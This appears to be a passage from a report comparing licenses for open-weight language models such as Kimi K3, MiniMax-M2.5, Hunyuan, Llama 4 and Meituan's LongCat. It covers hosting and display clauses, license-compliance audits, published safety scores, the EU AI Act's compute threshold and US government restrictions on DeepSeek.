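Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT license. This was the full MIT text with one added paragraph. Under Moonshot AI's addition, a commercial product or service that uses the model, or a derivative of it, must prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface if it has either

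- more than 100 million monthly active users, or
- more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Below both limits, the license works like ordinary MIT. If a product exceeds either one, the company must give Moonshot a visible credit but does not have to pay or ask permission. The limits apply to the product, not the whole company, so a large company could use K2 in a small product without displaying the credit.

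Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its Composer 2 model on the later Kimi K2.5. Willison recorded in *13 posts tagged “kimi”* that it did so through an authorized commercial partnership. A business of that size can negotiate its own terms, regardless of the public license.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it published in July 2026. Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls the license "modified MIT" and consistently describes the model as open-weight instead of open source.

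The K3 license keeps the display rule, with the new name and the same limits. Moonshot AI adds a condition for "Model as a Service" companies, which let other people query or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

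The $20 million figure refers to a product's monthly revenue in the display rule and to a whole corporate group's annual revenue, from any source, in the hosting rule. Once a large cloud company falls under the hosting rule, it also needs an agreement for separate commercial products that use K3.

A finished product with the model built into particular features does not count as Model as a Service, and neither does a marketplace that only relays requests to other hosts. Neither rule applies to purely internal use or to use through Moonshot's own service or its certified partners.

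K3 is no longer Moonshot's newest model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Hugging Face in early November. Before that, Franzen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot would use "an open license", which doesn't establish whether the hosting rule still applies.

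### MiniMax and Tencent

MiniMax (2026) wrote its own license for MiniMax-M2.5, released on 13 February 2026. Much of the text matches the Llama 4 license word for word, including the clause that ends the license of anyone who sues over infringement. MiniMax left out the user limit and the "Built with" requirement, and replaced the California courts with arbitration in Singapore. Its policy lists nine prohibited uses, including support for any military purpose and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Users must also promise not to "allow others" to use the model in these ways.

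Tencent's license for Hunyuan-A13B, from June 2025, is the most restrictive of the Chinese licenses compared here. It does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids using the model or its outputs there. This exclusion depends on where the model is used, rather than on where a company has its main office, as Meta's does. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users at the time of release must ask Tencent for a license. Tencent also forbids using the outputs to improve other AI models.

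### The terms side by side

| Model | License | Commercial limit | Forbidden uses | Territory | Naming duty | Patent grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.5 | MIT | None | None | No limit | None | Not mentioned; Meituan reserved its patents in the LongCat-2.0 card |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash | MIT | None | None | No limit | None | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3.5 | Apache 2.0 | None | None | No limit | None | Explicit |
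| Kimi K3 | Own, built on MIT | Agreement for model hosts with over $20m a year | Illegal use | No limit | "Kimi K3" in very large products | Not mentioned |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Own | None | Nine, including military | No limit | None | General grant of intellectual property |
| Hunyuan-A13B | Own | 100m users at release | Use policy; training other models | Not EU, UK or South Korea | None | General grant of intellectual property |
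| Llama 4 | Own | 700m users at release | Use policy | Not for EU companies or residents | "Built with Llama"; "Llama" in names of derived models | General grant of intellectual property |
| Muse Spark Open | Own | Over $20m a month | Use policy | None in Lambert's summary | "Built with Muse" | Unconfirmed |

Some of these developers have newer models, including GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Moonshot tightened its terms within a year, so a company choosing a newer model should read the license file in that model's repository.

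### Three users

A startup in Germany with annual revenue of €3 million could fine-tune LongCat-2.5, or any of the other models under MIT or Apache 2.0, and sell the result. It could do the same with Kimi K3, because it is far below both of Moonshot's limits, and with MiniMax-M2.5, as long as it turned away military customers. It could not use Llama 4 or Hunyuan-A13B, because it is based in Germany.

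A platform with 800 million monthly users would need a license from Meta, probably a competitor, to use Llama 4 if it already had more than 700 million users in March 2025. It would almost certainly exceed the revenue limit for Muse Spark Open. It could use Kimi K3 without permission unless it also sells access to models, but it must display "Kimi K3" on the screen if it builds the model into its main app. It could build LongCat into the app without mentioning Meituan.

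The third user is a cloud company with revenue of $500 million a year that wants to host a model and charge other businesses for access. Under the K3 license, it must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. Muse Spark Open also requires a separate license, since the company's revenue is about $42 million a month. The company can offer Llama 4 without permission, but it must display "Built with Llama" and follow Meta's use policy. MiniMax's ban on allowing others to misuse the model is hard for a host to follow because it cannot easily see what its customers are doing. If the company hosts LongCat, it has no obligations to Meituan and does not need to include a license notice.

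### Why some developers set conditions and others do not

A cloud company that hosts a developer's large open model pays for the machines but not the training, so it can charge less than the developer and take its customers. A hosting clause gives the developer some bargaining power. Lambert notes that several prominent developers use such clauses to set up revenue-sharing agreements with hosts. Researchers and small companies can still use the model for free.

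The newsletter Interconnected called Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A low threshold makes sense if the purpose is to make hosts pay. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The matching prices are consistent with hosts having to give Moonshot a share, but they don't prove it, since SiliconFlow charged Meituan's list price for LongCat-2.0 when no license gave it a reason to.

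The main argument against conditions is that they discourage use. Company lawyers know the MIT license and can approve it quickly, but they have to read a custom license in full, and the company then has to track its users and revenue. Moonshot counts the revenue of affiliates, so a small hosting company could need an agreement because a larger one bought it. Lambert considers complicated licenses an unnecessary risk for developers that are trying to win users back, as Meta is.

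License conditions may also be hard to enforce. According to Lambert, almost nobody complies with the display rules in the Llama and Kimi licenses, no court has tested the Muse license, and Meta will probably pursue only egregious violations. If so, the conditions mostly burden careful companies.

However, there is little evidence that a permissive license alone attracts many users. Lambert acknowledges that licenses have not determined which models people adopt so far, and finds that Western open-weight models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. LongCat's hosting record is consistent with this. Kimi K3 had seven providers on OpenRouter within days of its release, despite the hosting clause, whereas LongCat-2.0 had one in August, about a month after Meituan published the weights. Hosts seem to care more about customer demand for a model than about its license.

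Meituan, whose main business lies elsewhere, also has less need of a hosting clause than Moonshot does.

### Where LongCat stands

LongCat's MIT license has none of the extra conditions in Meta's Llama 4 license. The MIT license is common among Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

Patents are the exception, because Meituan reserves them. Meta, MiniMax and Tencent all grant rights under their "intellectual property" in general, which would ordinarily include any patents that the model uses. A company that meets Meta's conditions therefore gets broader patent rights from the Llama license than from LongCat's.

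## What license restrictions and the law change in practice

Fraud and hacking are crimes whichever model the offender uses, including one released under the MIT license. A license that restricts use also lets the developer act against an abuser without waiting for a prosecutor, and it can forbid things that the law allows, such as military planning. Meituan gave up both options for LongCat when it chose the MIT license.

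### The arguments over use restrictions

The best argument for restrictions is that they give the developer legal grounds to act. Suppose a marketing firm used Llama 4 to write fake reviews. Meta could end the firm's license and ask the cloud company running the model to end the firm's access. If the firm used downloaded LongCat weights instead, Meituan could do little more than report it to the authorities.

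However, the developer's claim may be weak. If copyright does not protect weights, the restriction is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the files from a third party without agreeing to its terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholars Henderson and Lemley, who argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile compared with conditions in the license text itself.

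Restrictions can also work without a lawsuit. Most established companies try to follow the licenses they accept, and a written rule helps an employee who objects to a project. But cautious companies also avoid uses the developer never meant to forbid. For example, a water company that wanted Llama 4 to summarize maintenance reports would have to decide whether that counts as operating critical infrastructure. Narrower wording and worked examples reduce this problem but don't remove it.

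The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid uses such as surveillance and generating misinformation. Like some other licenses, they require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative of it to pass on the restrictions too. But few application developers seem to do this, which limits how much the requirement helps.

The main practical objection to license restrictions is that nobody can recall published weights: Meta, for example, can end a license but cannot delete the files from a stranger's computer. Supporters of restrictions can answer that large models need expensive machines, which many users rent, and that a developer who learns of abuse can contact the machines' owner. This answer is stronger for LongCat-2.0 than for LongCat-Flash-Lite, which runs on much cheaper hardware.

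License terms are also unlikely to stop criminals, who are already willing to break the law. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese AI tool that tests network security and runs on a DeepSeek model.

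License restrictions probably have more effect on companies that have a reputation to protect and want to do something harmful but legal. If a surveillance contractor built a product on LongCat in a country where that is legal, Meituan would have no license term to invoke against it.

### Enforcement

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used one of Meta's early Llama models to build a chatbot for military use. Meta replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and broke Meta's use policy. Meta could cite the policy to disown the project, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

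Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licenses for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which a US appeals court treated such conditions as enforceable under copyright. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for violations of the GNU General Public License.

These cases are a better guide to MIT's notice condition than to Meta's use policy, because they did not concern forbidden uses. If a company sold copies of LongCat without the license text, Meituan could cite these cases as precedents, provided that copyright covers weights at all.

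### Audits of license compliance

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have audited what happens to licenses when programmers build models into applications. In the first audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of about 1.6 million models up to April 2025. They selected 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python programs that named them, and checked that the code actually loaded them. They then compared each model's license with the licenses in the application's repository.

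Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5% conflicted with the model's license. Licenses written for AI models, which often restrict use, were kept least often. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with these licenses kept a license of that kind. Nearly all the rest had a permissive license, and this change alone accounted for 85% of the conflicts. The study's term for the gradual loss of obligations is "license drift".

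The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the assumption that an application must include the terms of a use-restricted model even if its own code has a different license. Under two other sets of compatibility rules, which take less account of AI licenses, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same kind of link had conflicts. Many of these applications probably download the model when they run instead of including a copy. An MIT license on such an application does not relicense the model, but someone who reads only that license will not learn about the model's restrictions.

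The second audit is more relevant to LongCat because it covers permissive licenses: MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. Jewitt and colleagues use "permissive washing" for the practice of labeling a model or dataset with one of these licenses but leaving out the documents that the license requires. They started from 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application. In the chains where all three had permissive labels, they searched for the full license text and a copyright notice:

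| | Number audited | License text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Well-known publishers did no better than others. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, seven had both documents. Across 2,104 links from fully documented models to applications, the application had kept the model's copyright notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%.

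According to the audit, missing documents may leave later users without a valid license. That is possible, but a developer who labels a model "MIT" would have trouble suing people who relied on the label. LongCat-2.0 avoids the most common fault because its GitHub repository includes the license. The audit's figures may not apply to LongCat. The sample included only models with a declared training dataset (about 7% of models on Hugging Face), and Meituan names no datasets in the model cards for Flash-Chat and LongCat-2.0.

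Neither audit measured misuse. A harmless student project that omits Llama's use policy counts as a failure, while a fraudster who keeps every notice passes. To find out whether restrictions reduce misuse, researchers would have to compare how often similar models are abused with and without those restrictions.

### LongCat's published safety scores

Developers can also limit misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. In 2025, Meituan published safety scores for LongCat-Flash-Chat and five rivals. These are the results for the model as released, where higher is presumably better:

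| Model | Harmful | Criminal | Misinformation | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 83.98 | 91.24 | 81.72 | 93.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 82.79 | 87.83 | 83.17 | 98.80 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 80.82 | 89.13 | 77.76 | 98.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 53.91 | 77.19 | 42.68 | 96.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.19 | 81.58 | 45.49 | 98.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.56 | 87.58 | 54.91 | 100.00 |

LongCat came first in two categories and last in privacy. The card does not describe the test questions or say who judged the answers, so the large gaps under "Harmful" and "Misinformation" are hard to interpret. The privacy gap may be small in practice, because all six privacy scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, on which LongCat would have failed five and DeepSeek one.

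In the LongCat-2.0 model card, Meituan lists coding, agent and general scores but no safety scores. Even a good safety score would apply only to the released version, since downstream users can alter a model's safeguards.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. These duties took effect in August 2025 and also apply to developers outside the EU who make their models available there. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository can count as making it available.

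The Act relieves developers of free and open-source models from some of these duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Most models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
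| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify as open source, a model needs a license that lets people access, use, change and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. MIT and Apache 2.0 meet the license condition. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate license above a certain number of users. Llama 4's limit of 700 million users would disqualify it.

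The EU guidelines allow narrow, proportionate restrictions that protect safety. The EU's test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's on this point and on training data. The developer must still publish a summary of the training data, and the LongCat-2.0 model card does not contain one.

The relief rests on the idea that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But transparency does not remove the dangers of a very capable model, and the developer has fewer ways to correct a problem after publication. The Act therefore applies all the duties to models with systemic risk, whatever their license. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

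LongCat-2.0 is right at this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. With the figures that Meituan gives in the model card, the estimate is:

6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The unrounded result is 1.008 × 10<sup>25</sup>, less than 1% over the threshold. This margin is too small to show whether the true total exceeds the threshold, because Meituan gives only "~48 billion" parameters and "more than 35 trillion" tokens. With 47.5 billion active parameters and exactly 35 trillion tokens, the total would fall just below it.

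The rule of thumb also ignores the extra computation that long texts require, and the token count may not include training after the main run. Both would raise the total. However, 135 billion of LongCat-2.0's parameters are in a kind of lookup table, which needs little arithmetic. If Meituan counts some of these as active, the estimate is slightly too high. On balance, LongCat-2.0 is more likely to be above the threshold than below it.

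LongCat-2.5 may be further above the threshold. If Meituan made it by continuing to train LongCat-2.0, each additional trillion tokens would add about 0.03 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Qin reported several trillion tokens of long-text training. The Flash models, with about 27 billion active parameters, would have needed roughly 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, so a company that depends on the exemption should check the current rules. These duties fall mainly on Meituan. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, which few LongCat users could afford.

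### US government purchasing

A permissive license also does not override rules on what a government may buy. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). The department issued the order in late July 2026 and disclosed it in October. The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, The Korea Times, 2026).

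The department's reasons include the location of DeepSeek's servers and the Chinese government's possible access to sensitive data. Running downloaded weights on an agency's own machines would avoid both problems but still violate the order, which also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes another concern from the order, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply to their national security systems.

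The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2303 FASCSA orders* (2026) extends the ban on purchasing products excluded by this type of order to contractors' use of them.

The order names DeepSeek and its affiliates. As of 9 November 2026, Franzen, writing for VentureBeat, had found no public federal restriction on purchase or use that named Meituan or LongCat-2.5.

In their report, published on 20 November, the House committees cautioned American companies against using Chinese open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The report has no legal force of its own. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid to remove, but considers models harder to trace because people can adapt, rename and pass them on without disclosing their origin. Few applications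 keep copyright notices, which supports that concern.

The Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule was meant to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It would add a disclosure duty that the MIT license does not impose.

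Chinese law could affect LongCat more directly. Chan reported that in October Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If the final rules covered LongCat, Meituan might be unable to publish new weights abroad, but people who already have copies of earlier weights would keep their rights under the MIT license.
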